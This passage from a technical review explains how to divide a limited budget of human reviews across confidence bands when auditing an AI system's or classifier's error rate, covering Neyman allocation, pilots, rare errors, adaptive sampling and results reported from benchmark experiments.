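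They tested the method on synthetic catalogues of a million products because they could not publish results from Amazon's own data. The simulated audits covered 500, 1,000 or 2,000 products. After the audit, the weighted rate rose or fell by 25% or 50%. Uncorrected classifier output overstated the rate by as much as 350%, and an older correction was off by up to 90%. The new estimate, the median over many classifier thresholds, was biased by less than about 6% of the true rate in every scenario shown, even with a classifier that found only half the defects. Their best 95% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

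A single estimate can still be imprecise even when bias is low. For the example above, with 10% of products defective at the baseline and 1,000 audits, the paper's approximate variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points around a true rate of 2.5%. With a classifier that finds 90% of the defects, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 points.

Some older methods have been rejected because they assume that the average weight of a defective product stays constant over time. Amazon's quality programmes often target the products with the largest weights, so the average changes. Loss-weighted quotas have the same problem, because last year's μ_h will be out of date if an organisation corrects its most harmful errors first.

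### Many questions with one labelling budget

The cost formula also applies when the groups are separate questions, each with its own answer to estimate. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a company that has cheap AI predictions for many tasks and a limited budget for human labels to correct them. For each task q they define a weight w_q for how much accuracy matters there, a cost c_q per label, and a "rectification difficulty" A_q, which is the variance left in the human answers after making the best use of the AI prediction. Minimising the weighted sum of squared errors gives

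n_q proportional to √(w_q A_q/c_q).

With w_q = W_h² and A_q = S_h², this is the cost-adjusted rule for a single overall rate.

The difficulty A_q isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it as labels come in. It starts with three labels per task, then gives each further label to the task with the largest w_q Â_q/(c_q n_q²). Â_q is a deliberately high estimate of the difficulty, so that a task isn't passed over just because its first few labels happened to agree. This ratio is the reduction in weighted error per unit of cost, which the best quotas make equal in every band.

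In a simulation with 100 tasks, this method matched the error of equal quotas with 18% to 23% fewer labels at budgets of 1,000 to 2,000. On real data from a 68-question survey, where a language model had also predicted each respondent's answers, it needed only 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels at budgets of 2,000 or more, and equal quotas did better below about 1,650. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results at small budgets mainly to yes-or-no questions. If the early answers to one of them mostly agree, its estimated variance falls and the method stops collecting answers to it while the estimate is still inaccurate. Audits of rare errors can have the same problem.

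One study had no real prices for its survey, so it used made-up costs and weights with different amounts of spread. With 2,000 labels and equal costs, its method's error was 2.7% lower than that of equal quotas. The reduction ranged from 1.8% to 8.0% with unequal costs and from 3.2% to 15.4% with unequal weights. It reached 40% only when weights, costs and difficulties moved together. These results fit the cost formula, in which moderate differences in cost have little effect on the variance.

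### The overall rate against the rate in each band

Setting the weights w_q involves a choice that auditors of confidence bands also face. The quotas that are best for estimating the overall error rate are not best for estimating the rate in each band, which an organisation may need to know when deciding whether to move its cutoff.

"Knowing each band equally well" can mean that every band's error rate has the same standard error in percentage points, or the same standard error relative to its own size. The first requires quotas proportional to S_h², which puts 620 of 1,000 reviews in band D. The second requires quotas proportional to (1 − p_h)/p_h, which puts 755 in band A. The table shows both plans for the worked example, with equal review costs and standard errors in percentage points.

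| Plan | Quotas A, B, C, D | Overall | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 340, 281, 218, 161 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Same error in points | 19, 76, 285, 620 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Same relative error | 755, 186, 44, 15 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 425, 250, 175, 150 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Both equal-precision plans estimate the overall rate less precisely than a random draw (standard error 0.50 points) that ignores the bands. A standard error of 1.6 points is too large to be useful in band A, where the error rate is 0.5%.

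Statistical offices face the same conflict when one survey has to serve a whole country and each of its regions. Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, describe a compromise by Costa, Satorra and Ventura:

n_h = k × (proportional quota) + (1 − k) × (equal quota),

with k between 0 and 1. A value near 1 favours the overall estimate and a value near 0 favours the small groups.

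The last row of the table uses k = 1/2. Its variance for the overall rate is only 3% above the minimum, and the rule can be used without knowing the standard deviations. The variance is low because proportional quotas give band A too many reviews and equal quotas give it too few, so the two errors partly cancel. In the earlier variation with 94% of the cases in band A, the same rule would have 23% more variance than Neyman allocation, not much better than the 30% for proportional quotas.

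Another compromise, power allocation, makes quotas proportional to N_h^p. A power of 1 gives proportional quotas, 0 gives equal ones, and 1/2 gives the square-root rule. In *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, Molefe and Clark (2015) tested it on a planned survey of 10,000 people in the 26 Swiss cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. They scored each plan by the squared errors of the canton estimates plus the squared error of the national one, with adjustable priorities. With cantons weighted in proportion to population and moderate priority on the national estimate, power allocation scored 0.668, the same as the computed optimum. Proportional quotas scored 0.701 and equal quotas scored 1.

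Molefe and Clark assumed the same variance within every canton, but variance differs greatly between confidence bands. In the worked example, the square-root rule happens to do well, giving an estimate with 4% more variance than Neyman allocation, because the smaller bands have the larger standard deviations.

An auditor who has guesses of the standard deviations can state the priorities directly. Give the variance of the overall rate a priority G and the variance of band h's own rate a priority v_h, and minimise the weighted sum. The Lagrange steps are the same as before and give

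n_h proportional to S_h √((G W_h² + v_h)/c_h).

Setting every v_h to zero gives the cost-adjusted rule. Setting G to zero and every v_h to 1 gives quotas proportional to S_h/√c_h, which don't depend on the sizes of the bands.

If priorities are hard to put into numbers, precision limits may be easier to set. In *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012), Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou set a maximum relative error for each stratum and for the whole population, and find the smallest sample that meets every limit. With a fixed budget, a limit on a band's error means a minimum number of reviews for that band. Limiting band D's standard error to 2.5 points takes 256 reviews, which raises the variance of the overall rate by 5%.

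## How can the variance in each band be known before its cases are reviewed?

All the quotas so far use the within-band standard deviations S_h, which nobody knows before reviewing cases in the band. An organisation can guess them from earlier audits, the confidence scores or a pilot, or it can revise its guesses after every review.

The guesses of S_h only need roughly the right ratios between bands, because multiplying every S_h by the same number leaves the quotas unchanged. Suppose a new version of the model doubles all four error rates in the worked example. Quotas based on the old rates then give only 0.2% more variance than the best quotas. If only band A's error rate rises, from 0.5% to 2%, the old quotas give 12% more variance than the best ones.

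### Past audits

An organisation that audits regularly can estimate each band's standard deviation as √(p(1 − p)), using last year's error rate for p. It sets the quotas before anyone sees this year's outcomes, so the stratified estimate stays unbiased even if the error rates have changed.

A single earlier audit gives little information about a band where errors are rare. With the Neyman quota of 340 reviews, reviewers find no errors in band A in 18% of audits, which makes the estimate of its standard deviation, S_A, zero. Four such audits together contain 1,360 reviews and about seven errors from band A, and the chance of finding none falls to 0.1%. With seven errors, the estimate of S_A is still uncertain by about a fifth, but misestimating S_A by that much raises the variance of the overall estimate by only about 1%.

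Old reviews help estimate the variance in each band only if the old decisions resemble the new ones. A replacement model may score cases differently, so that the band from 0.95 to 0.99 contains a different mix of cases with a different error rate.

### The confidence scores

Scores exist for every case before any review. Suppose a decision with score s has a probability of 1 − s of being wrong, as it would if the scores were calibrated. Outcomes in a band then vary for two reasons. A decision with a given score may turn out right or wrong, which contributes s(1 − s), and the scores differ from case to case. The working variance, a stand-in for the true S_h², adds the two parts:

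working variance = (mean of s(1 − s) within the band) + (variance of s across the band).

Suppose half the cases in band D score 0.82 and half score 0.88. The first part of the working variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the scores p, is (0.1476 + 0.1056)/2 = 0.1266. The second part, the variance of the scores, is 0.03² = 0.0009 because every score lies 0.03 from the mean. The working variance is therefore 0.1275, which gives a standard deviation of 0.357, compared with the true value of 0.400.

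For right-or-wrong outcomes, the sum always equals s̄(1 − s̄), where s̄ is the band's average score, so the calculation needs only the average score of each band. Here the sum is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The second part is tiny in a narrow band, but it makes up a third of the total in a single band with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

When errors differ in harm, the two parts have to be calculated separately. If a wrong decision on a case would do harm ℓ, the first part becomes the mean of ℓ²s(1 − s) and the second becomes the variance of ℓ(1 − s). In a band where every case scores 0.9, and a wrong decision would do harm 1 in half the cases and 10 in the other half, the first part is 4.545 and the second is 0.2025, for a total of 4.7475. The earlier formula for unequal harm gives the same total for an error rate of 10%.

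Fisch, Maynez and colleagues introduced an allocation rule of this kind in 2024 as part of StratPPI, a method that uses a small number of human labels to correct a model's labels within each stratum. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe the rule as a heuristic that gives more labels to strata where the labels are more uncertain. Their method sorts a language model's answers into equally large strata by the confidence of a second model that judges them, and they offer the rule as an alternative to proportional allocation across those strata.

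If the scores in the worked example are spread evenly within each band, the average scores are 0.995, 0.97, 0.925 and 0.85, and the working standard deviations are 0.071, 0.171, 0.263 and 0.357. Score-based allocation gives quotas of 328, 330, 204 and 138. The resulting variance is only 1.2% above the minimum, even though the scores overstate band B's error rate by half and understate band D's by a quarter.

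The method fails when every score in a band is 100%, because the band's working variance is then zero and it would get no reviews. Choi and colleagues allowed such scores when they asked models to give their probability of being right as a whole number from 1 to 100. Assuming a minimum error rate, such as 0.5%, prevents a variance of zero. Overconfident scores cause a milder form of the problem by making a band look less variable than it is.

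### A pilot, and the trap of rare errors

In a pilot, reviewers check a few random cases from each band. The organisation estimates each band's standard deviation, S_h, directly from the results and uses those estimates to allocate the remaining reviews.

When errors are rare, a small pilot often finds none. A pilot of ten reviews per band finds no error in band A 95% of the time, in B 82%, in C 43% and in D 11%. When a band has no errors in the pilot, its estimated error rate and standard deviation are zero, and the Neyman formula gives it no further reviews. More than 99% of pilots leave at least one band with an estimated standard deviation of zero. In about 4% of pilots all four are zero, and the formula cannot be used.

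Leaving band A with ten reviews would make the overall estimate much less precise. The average of ten reviews there has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Multiplied by the band's weight of 0.60, that is 1.3 points, more than three times the standard error of the whole estimate under Neyman allocation.

The usual repair adds half an error and one review to the pilot's counts:

p̃_h = (errors + 1/2) / (reviews + 1).

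Choi and colleagues add half an error and one extra review to a pilot of ten reviews per stratum. If the ten reviews contain no errors, p̃ is 0.5/11 = 4.5% and the standard deviation is 0.21. The true standard deviation in band A is 0.07, so the correction makes the band look three times as variable as it is. The correction amounts to a prior guess that half of all decisions are wrong, and ten real reviews are too few to outweigh it.

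The table shows what happens after a fairly typical pilot, which finds no errors in A or B, one in C and two in D. The pilot uses 40 reviews, leaving 960. The last column gives the variance relative to oracle Neyman allocation.

| Source of the guesses | S for A, B, C, D | Quotas A, B, C, D | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.071, 0.140, 0.271, 0.400 | 340, 281, 218, 161 | 1.00 |
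| Scores | 0.071, 0.171, 0.263, 0.357 | 328, 330, 204, 138 | 1.01 |
| Pilot with the repair | 0.208, 0.208, 0.343, 0.419 | 517, 215, 142, 86 after the pilot | 1.23 |

The pilot does worse than equal quotas (1.07), which need no guesses, but better than proportional ones (1.50).

A larger pilot corrects the guess for band A. If a hundred reviews find no error, the repaired standard deviation is 0.070, almost exactly the true value. But a hundred reviews in each band would use 40% of the budget, so it matters how much those reviews count in the final estimate.

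The organisation could also change the prior guess. If it counts the scores' prediction of 0.5% errors in band A as 100 imaginary reviews, ten pilot reviews with no errors give an estimated error rate of (0 + 0.5)/(10 + 100), or 0.45%, and a standard deviation of 0.067. This works well only if the scores predict the error rate well.

### Estimating the error rate after a pilot

A pilot breaks a condition of the proof that the stratified estimate is unbiased, because its outcomes determine the later quotas. Choi and colleagues solve the problem with an estimator that treats the pilot cases and the other cases separately. Let m_h be the number of pilot reviews in band h, x_h the number of errors they found, and p̂_2h the error rate among the later reviews. The estimate for the band is

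p̂_h = (x_h + (N_h − m_h) p̂_2h) / N_h.

The estimate for each band counts the pilot's errors once and uses the later reviews to estimate the number of errors among the cases outside the pilot. The overall estimate is Σ W_h p̂_h, as before, and it is unbiased.

1. Take the pilot's results as given. The number x_h is then known and the later quotas are fixed.
2. The later reviews are a random sample of the N_h − m_h cases outside the pilot, so the expected value of p̂_2h is the error rate among those cases.
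3. Multiplying that rate by N_h − m_h gives the number of wrong decisions outside the pilot. Adding x_h gives all the wrong decisions in the band, N_h p_h, and dividing by N_h gives p_h.
4. This holds for every possible pilot, so it also holds on average over pilots. The weights W_h then give the overall error rate p.

The argument requires at least one later review in every band that still has unreviewed cases.

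Averaging all of a band's reviews can give a biased estimate of its error rate. Suppose band A has a true error rate of 0.5%, and the organisation reviews 490 more cases there only if a pilot of ten reviews finds an error. In 95% of audits the pilot finds none, so the pooled error rate is zero. In the other 5% the pilot usually finds one error in ten, but the 490 further reviews dilute that high rate, so it no longer offsets the zeros. Over many audits the pooled rate averages 0.034%, about a fifteenth of the true rate.

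The pooled average is biased because the pilot's weight in it depends on the pilot's results. When errors are uncommon, finding more of them in the pilot raises the band's estimated variance and therefore its later quota, which lowers the pilot's weight. High pilot results then count for less than low ones, so the pooled rate is too low on average. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* also warns about this dependence, which it describes as a known issue in adaptive stratified sampling.

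The bias is much smaller when every band gets a reasonable number of later reviews. With ten pilot reviews per band and the half-error repair, pooling lowers the estimate in the worked example by roughly 0.03 percentage points, less than a tenth of the standard error.

Choi and colleagues' estimator avoids the bias by giving the pilot reviews almost no weight. In band A, a pilot review represents one decision, compared with about 116 for each later review. A pilot of 40 reviews in total wastes about 4% of the budget. A pilot of 100 reviews per band wastes 40%, and the variance is then at least 1.67 times the minimum even if the later quotas are perfect. Proportional allocation with no pilot would give a lower variance.

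The proof leaves room for an estimator that wastes less. Write p̂_1h for the error rate in the pilot. Both p̂_1h and p̂_2h are equal to p_h on average over all possible pilots, so

a_h p̂_1h + (1 − a_h) p̂_2h

is unbiased for any weight a_h chosen before the pilot. Choi and colleagues' estimator is the case a_h = m_h/N_h, which is 0.00017 for ten reviews in band A. A better choice is the share of the band's reviews that the organisation expects the pilot to make up, for instance from score-based quotas.

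### Small pilots in experiments with treatments

Economists have studied small pilots more closely than auditors have. Their experiments compare a treated group with an untreated one, and Neyman allocation assigns more people to the group whose outcomes vary more. If a share π of the people receive the treatment, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to σ₁²/π + σ₀²/(1 − π), where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of outcomes in the treated and untreated groups. The same formula applies to an audit with two bands of equal size. The alternative to Neyman allocation is balanced assignment, with half the people in each group.

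Cai and Rafi (2024), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that Neyman allocation with standard deviations estimated from a small pilot does worse than balanced assignment whenever the true ratio of the two groups' standard deviations (σ₁/σ₀) falls within an interval around 1. The width of that interval depends on the pilot's size and the shape of the outcome distribution. With normally distributed outcomes, it runs from 0.70 to 1.43 for a pilot of 20 people and from 0.81 to 1.23 for a pilot of 50. With strongly skewed (chi-squared) outcomes, it runs from 0.49 to 2.22 for a pilot of 20 and from 0.64 to 1.61 for a pilot of 50.

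The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the pilot's size and widens with the kurtosis of the outcomes, which measures how much of their variance comes from rare extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution. For right-or-wrong outcomes it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 3.25 in band D and 198 in band A. Cai and Rafi advise against trusting a small pilot for outcomes with high kurtosis, which include rare errors.

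With two groups, Neyman allocation can at most halve the variance relative to an equal split, while a misleading pilot can raise it without limit. Typical losses are smaller. When the two groups had equal standard deviations and the pilot had 20 people, the estimated allocation gave 2.9% more mean squared error than an equal split for normal outcomes and about 17% more for skewed outcomes. With 50 people in the pilot, the increases were 1.5% and 6.4%.

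Cai and Rafi also looked at ten completed field experiments and found that the two groups usually had similar standard deviations. In one savings experiment the ratios of the standard deviations were as high as 3.13, but a few people had saved very large amounts. The researchers would have needed a pilot a quarter to half the size of the whole experiment before the estimated allocation did better than an equal split.

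*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) proposes a rule for how much a pilot should change the design. The rule is to compute a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and apply the Neyman formula to the midpoints. For example, if the intervals are 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.30, the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, and the first group gets 60% of the people.

For outcomes between 0 and 1, the interval for a group's standard deviation is the pilot estimate plus or minus √(2 ln(1/b)/(M − 1)), where M is the number of pilot observations in the group and b is the error allowed at each end. The rule cuts the interval off at 0 and at 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible. At Yamin's 95% confidence level, b is 0.0125, and with ten pilot observations per group the margin is 0.99. Both intervals therefore run from 0 to 0.5 whatever the pilot found, and the rule splits the sample equally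 between the groups. Exact intervals for yes-or-no outcomes are narrower.

The rule also avoids a problem that arises when errors are rare. If a group's pilot outcomes are all the same, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so the estimated Neyman allocation gives it no observations. The rule still gives it some, because the upper end of its interval is above zero. In simulations based on four published experiments, the estimated Neyman allocation assigned nobody to some group in six of nine designs when the pilot had 30 people. The average loss of Yamin's rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of balanced assignment.

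Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations for a total budget of n, or about 100 for a budget of 1,000. Divided equally among four bands, the pilot would give each band 25 reviews, and 25 reviews of band A find no error 88% of the time.

These results come from experiments with treatments and apply only partly to audits. Treated and untreated groups tend to be about equally variable, so there is little to gain from unequal assignment. In the worked example, by contrast, the bands' standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.40, and the gain over proportional allocation could in principle be as large as one divided by the weight of the smallest band, or twentyfold. There is therefore more reason to use unequal quotas in audits. There is also more reason to distrust a small pilot, because the errors that audits look for are rarer than the outcomes in most of these experiments.

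### Updating after every review

The organisation can revise its guesses about each band's variance after each review instead of relying on a single pilot. Bennett and Carvalho proposed an early version of this approach in 2010 for estimating the precision of web classifiers. They sorted a classifier's decisions into bins by score and adjusted the sampling as labels came in.

One way to do this is to run Kadane's step-by-step method with variances estimated from the reviews so far. This rule is called greedy because it always takes the largest immediate gain. It has the same problem as the pilot, because a band with no errors so far has an estimated variance of zero and never gets another review that could correct the estimate. Ye and colleagues guard against this by using deliberately high estimates.

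*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) instead uses random draws, an idea from Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling makes repeated choices under uncertainty by acting each time on one randomly drawn guess about the world.

1. Review a few random cases in every band, at least two.
2. For each band, draw a plausible variance at random. With n_h reviews so far and a sample variance of s_h², the draw is (ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²)/X, where X comes from a chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom. The constants ν₀ and s₀² act as ν₀ imaginary reviews with variance s₀².
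3. Multiply each draw by N_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)). Apart from a constant, this is the reduction that Kadane's method compares between bands, with the drawn variance in place of the true one.
4. Review one random case from the band with the largest result, update its sample variance, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose ν₀ is 2, s₀² is 0.07, and ten reviews of band A have found no errors. The sample variance is zero, but the drawn standard deviation lies between about 0.08 and 0.18 in 90% of draws, so band A keeps getting reviews. As the number of reviews in a band grows, the draws settle near its sample variance. A neglected band is eventually reviewed again, because dividing by n_h(n_h + 1) keeps lowering the results of the bands being reviewed.

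Morikawa and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of bands, the share of reviews in each band converges to the Neyman share as the number of reviews grows. They also prove that the ratio of the resulting variance to the smallest possible variance converges to 1, and that the estimate converges to the true value and, in large samples, has the same normal distribution that oracle Neyman allocation would give. The proofs assume that every band has some variance, that cases within a band are independent, and that each result arrives before the next choice.

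These long-run results don't guarantee anything for 1,000 reviews. The algorithm averages all of a band's reviews together, so the pooling bias disappears only as reviews accumulate. The formula in step 2 also comes from a model with normally distributed outcomes. After 340 reviews and two errors in band A, the draws vary by only about 13% either way, although the true variance could easily be half or twice the estimate. Morikawa and colleagues use the normal model to choose bands, and their proofs don't require it to be true.

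The algorithm was tested on an invented population of 100,000 cases in five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%, a setup that resembles an audit by confidence band. For budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels, its mean squared error was 0.99 to 1.14 times that of oracle Neyman allocation. The ratio was 1.36 to 1.49 for equal quotas, 4.7 to 79 for the greedy rule, and 3.8 to 38 for a single small pilot without any repair.

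They also ran it on real data. They trained a text classifier on a public collection of online comments, sorted the test comments into five equal-sized groups by the classifier's confidence, and recorded which classifications were wrong. The error rate fell from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives the mean squared error relative to oracle Neyman allocation, from 500 simulated audits at each budget.

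| Labels | Equal quotas | Single pilot, no repair | Greedy rule | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 8.35 | 17.2 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.7 | 33.6 | 1.08 |

The 0.90 is probably noise, since ratios from 500 simulated audits can easily be off by about 9%. At 2,000 labels, oracle Neyman allocation gave the least confident group 703 labels and TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average, while the greedy rule gave it 1,506. The two rules without a repair get worse relative to the oracle as the budget grows. Once they stop sampling a group, it keeps only its few early labels however large the budget, so the error it contributes stays the same while the oracle's total error shrinks.

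Equal quotas are the fairer comparison because the groups are equally large, so they are also proportional. TS-Neyman lowered the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal quotas. Results were available after every label in that comparison, but a team of reviewers working in parallel gets them in batches. Morikawa and colleagues say that batches, delays and very small first rounds can still distort the early quotas, and they recommend minimum quotas for each group.

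## How much precision has unequal review gained in experiments?

In 2026, three teams published experiments comparing unequal quotas with proportional ones in the same bands. All three used benchmarks, which are collections of questions or answers whose correct label or human judgement is already recorded. A program hides the labels, reveals only those an allocation rule selects, and compares the resulting estimate with the true value. Repeating this thousands of times gives the rule's mean squared error, which no organisation can measure in a real audit.

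Simulated audits are easier than real ones in some respects. The recorded labels count as correct, so the simulated reviewers make no mistakes. Errors are also much more common in most benchmarks than among the decisions a system accepts automatically, and the gain from Neyman allocation depends heavily on how rare errors are.

### When most scores fall in one band

Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They sorted the answers by stated confidence into five bands of width 0.2 and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. With 200 labels, the root mean squared error was 4.56 percentage points under equal quotas, 2.46 under proportional quotas and 2.41 under oracle Neyman allocation.

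A random draw of 200 answers that ignores the bands would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Compared with this, proportional quotas removed about a fifth of the variance, while equal quotas nearly tripled it. Oracle Neyman allocation had 4% less variance than proportional quotas. That difference is barely distinguishable from noise, because their typical errors differ by 2% and each, estimated from 5,000 simulated audits, is uncertain by about 1%.

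Choi and colleagues attribute the poor result of equal quotas to the crowding of confidence scores in a few large bands. Crowding also explains the near tie between proportional and Neyman allocation. Suppose the top band holds 90% of the answers, and 13.5% of those and 73.5% of the rest are wrong. These figures are invented but give the right overall error rate. Proportional allocation then gives the top band 180 of the 200 labels, and Neyman allocation gives it 175. Equal quotas across four bands would give it only 50, and the standard error would be about 4.4 points.

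The standard deviations in this example are 0.34 in the top band and 0.44 elsewhere, too close for Neyman allocation to gain much even if the bands were equally large. Choi and colleagues saw the same overall pattern on a second exam, which had questions about images, though the results varied more at small budgets.

### Quotas guessed from a smaller model

The oracle in that experiment knows the true standard deviations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested a rule that an organisation could use. The rule takes its bands and its guesses at the standard deviations from a smaller, cheaper model that answers the same questions. It does not use the audited model's own confidence.

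1. The smaller model answers each question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one band. The rest go into four bands of equal size, ordered by how widely the ten answers scatter. The measure of scatter is called semantic entropy.
3. For each band, the rule computes p_h, the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.
4. The quota is proportional to N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75).

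The added 0.75 keeps the quotas close to proportional. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the factor in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no band's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's. Liu and colleagues chose 0.75 because it gave the lowest average error on the benchmark they also used to compare allocation rules. This makes the rule look slightly better than it is, but values from 0.5 to 1 did almost as well.

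The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of its value for a random draw without bands. The benchmark is MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 exam questions, and the audited model is Qwen-3.5 9B. Each figure comes from 3,000 simulated audits.

| Quotas | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels | 800 labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95.0 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 90.9 |
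| Proportional | 92.6 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 91.4 |
| Square-root rule | 89.3 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Guessed from the smaller model | 85.7 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| Oracle Neyman | 84.3 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 82.8 |

With 100 labels, the guessed quotas' five-point lead over the oracle is simulation noise, apart from any effect of rounding, because the oracle's quotas give the smallest possible variance for these bands. A ratio based on 3,000 audits can easily be off by three points, so the figures for a single budget are weak evidence of small differences. The averages are more reliable, and they place the guessed quotas about eight points below proportional ones, well beyond the noise, and within noise of the oracle.

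Banding with proportional quotas removed 8.6% of the variance on average, and unequal quotas removed another 7.7 percentage points. Unequal quotas need about 8% fewer labels than proportional quotas in the same bands to reach the same precision.

The paper's headline savings are larger because they are measured against a random draw without bands, on different pairs of models, and so combine the gain from banding with the gain from unequal quotas. On MMLU-Redux, the rule matched the precision of 200 randomly drawn labels with 144, a saving of 28%. It needed 266 labels instead of 340 on MMLU-Pro (22%), 22 instead of 30 on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions (27%), and 68 instead of 80 on a benchmark with images (15%).

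### The gain from banding alone

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* separates the two gains on a wider range of data. Three of its four datasets record which of two AI responses people preferred, with scores from two language models acting as judges. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. For this dataset, the paper estimates the share of each system's answers that the cited evidence supports, using scores from an automatic checker. The main experiments divide each natural group of cases, such as a type of task, into ten score bands and label a quarter of the cases.

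Banding with proportional quotas always reduced the error. On the preference data, a draw without score bands had 1.07 to 1.62 times the mean squared error of a banded draw. For most of the 19 question-answering systems, it had 1.5 to 3 times the error. The gain disappeared when the experimenters shuffled the scores among the cases, so it came from the information in the scores.

Banding removes the variance between bands, which is large when some bands contain almost all good answers and others almost all bad ones. Among automatically accepted decisions, the bands are more alike because the decisions in nearly every band are mostly right. In the worked example, banding alone removes only 8% of the variance.

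Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, found that the gain varies widely between datasets. They grouped images by a prediction of whether an image classifier had classified them correctly. This cut the number of labels needed to about a fifth on one dataset and about a tenth on another, but saved none on a third. Neyman quotas only sometimes improved on proportional ones.

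Grouping decisions by the model's label may work better than grouping them by its score. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues compared several predictors of whether people would agree with a language model's judgement of how relevant a document is to a search query. The label the model assigned predicted agreement better than the probability it attached to that label, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. An auditor of accept-or-reject decisions could therefore try separating acceptances from rejections before dividing either group by score.

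Merlo and colleagues report that proportional sampling from such groups needs up to 85% fewer human checks than simple random sampling for the same margin of error. That figure warrants some caution because their procedure adds one case at a time and stops when the estimated margin falls below 0.05, so a run that happens to find few disagreements early can stop too soon. Each result is also an average of only ten runs.

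### The gain from score-based quotas

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* keeps the bands fixed and replaces proportional quotas with score-based ones. The mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and rose for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The median reduction was 4.6%, but the average was only 1.7% because the error rose so much for a few systems.

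The system with the largest gain had five bands in which every answer received the same human verdict. The score-based quotas moved many of the labels wasted on those bands to bands where verdicts differed. For the system with the largest loss, the scores were close to 1 in a band where 23% of the answers were bad, so the rule cut that band's quota from 25 labels to five.

On the preference data, score-based quotas changed the error by anything from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase. The largest reduction was on HelpSteer3 scored by Qwen, where the best possible quotas would have reduced error by 11.1%. With only 5% of the cases labelled, the reduction there shrank to 2.6%. About 100 labels had to cover 40 strata with at least two in each, so few could be reallocated.

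The next table compares mean squared errors under unequal quotas with those under proportional quotas in the same bands, where 1 means no difference.

| Population | Unequal quotas | Error relative to proportional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro (Choi and colleagues) | Oracle Neyman | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B on MMLU-Redux (Liu and colleagues) | Guessed from a smaller model | 0.92 |
| Same | Oracle Neyman | 0.91 |
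| Eight preference settings (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*) | Score-based | 0.93 to 1.04 |
| 19 question-answering systems (same paper) | Score-based | Median 0.95, from 0.51 to 1.72 |
| Worked example | Oracle Neyman | 0.67 |

Neyman allocation would gain much more precision in the worked example than unequal quotas typically gained in the experiments, because the example's standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.40. The comment classifier that Morikawa and colleagues audited falls between these cases. At budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels, oracle Neyman allocation had about 17% less error on that classifier than equal quotas, which were also proportional.

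The benchmark results probably understate how much precision unequal quotas could gain when errors are rare. An auditor might not achieve that gain, though, because rare errors also make the standard deviations harder to guess.

### Correcting the estimate with the scores

Scores can also enter the estimate itself. Each score s implies a predicted error rate of 1 − s for its case, and the average prediction over all the cases in a band is known without any review. The residual is the difference between what a reviewer finds (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and the prediction. The corrected estimate adds the two:

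p̂_corrected = (average prediction over all N cases) + Σ W_h × (average residual in band h's sample).

Suppose the average score in band D is 0.85, so the predicted error rate is 15%. Reviewers find errors in 20% of a sample whose average score is 0.86, which gives a predicted error rate of 14%. The average residual is 6 points, so the corrected estimate for the band is 15 + 6 = 21%. This is higher than 20% because the sample was slightly easier than the band as a whole. If quotas are fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the scores are badly wrong, because the sampled residuals measure the error in the predictions.

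The first term in the formula has no sampling error, because it covers every case. Only the residuals vary from sample to sample, so the variance is Σ W_h²S_e,h²/n_h (ignoring the correction for sampling without replacement), where S_e,h is the standard deviation of the residuals in band h. The best quotas follow from the same Lagrange steps as before:

n_h proportional to W_h S_e,h.

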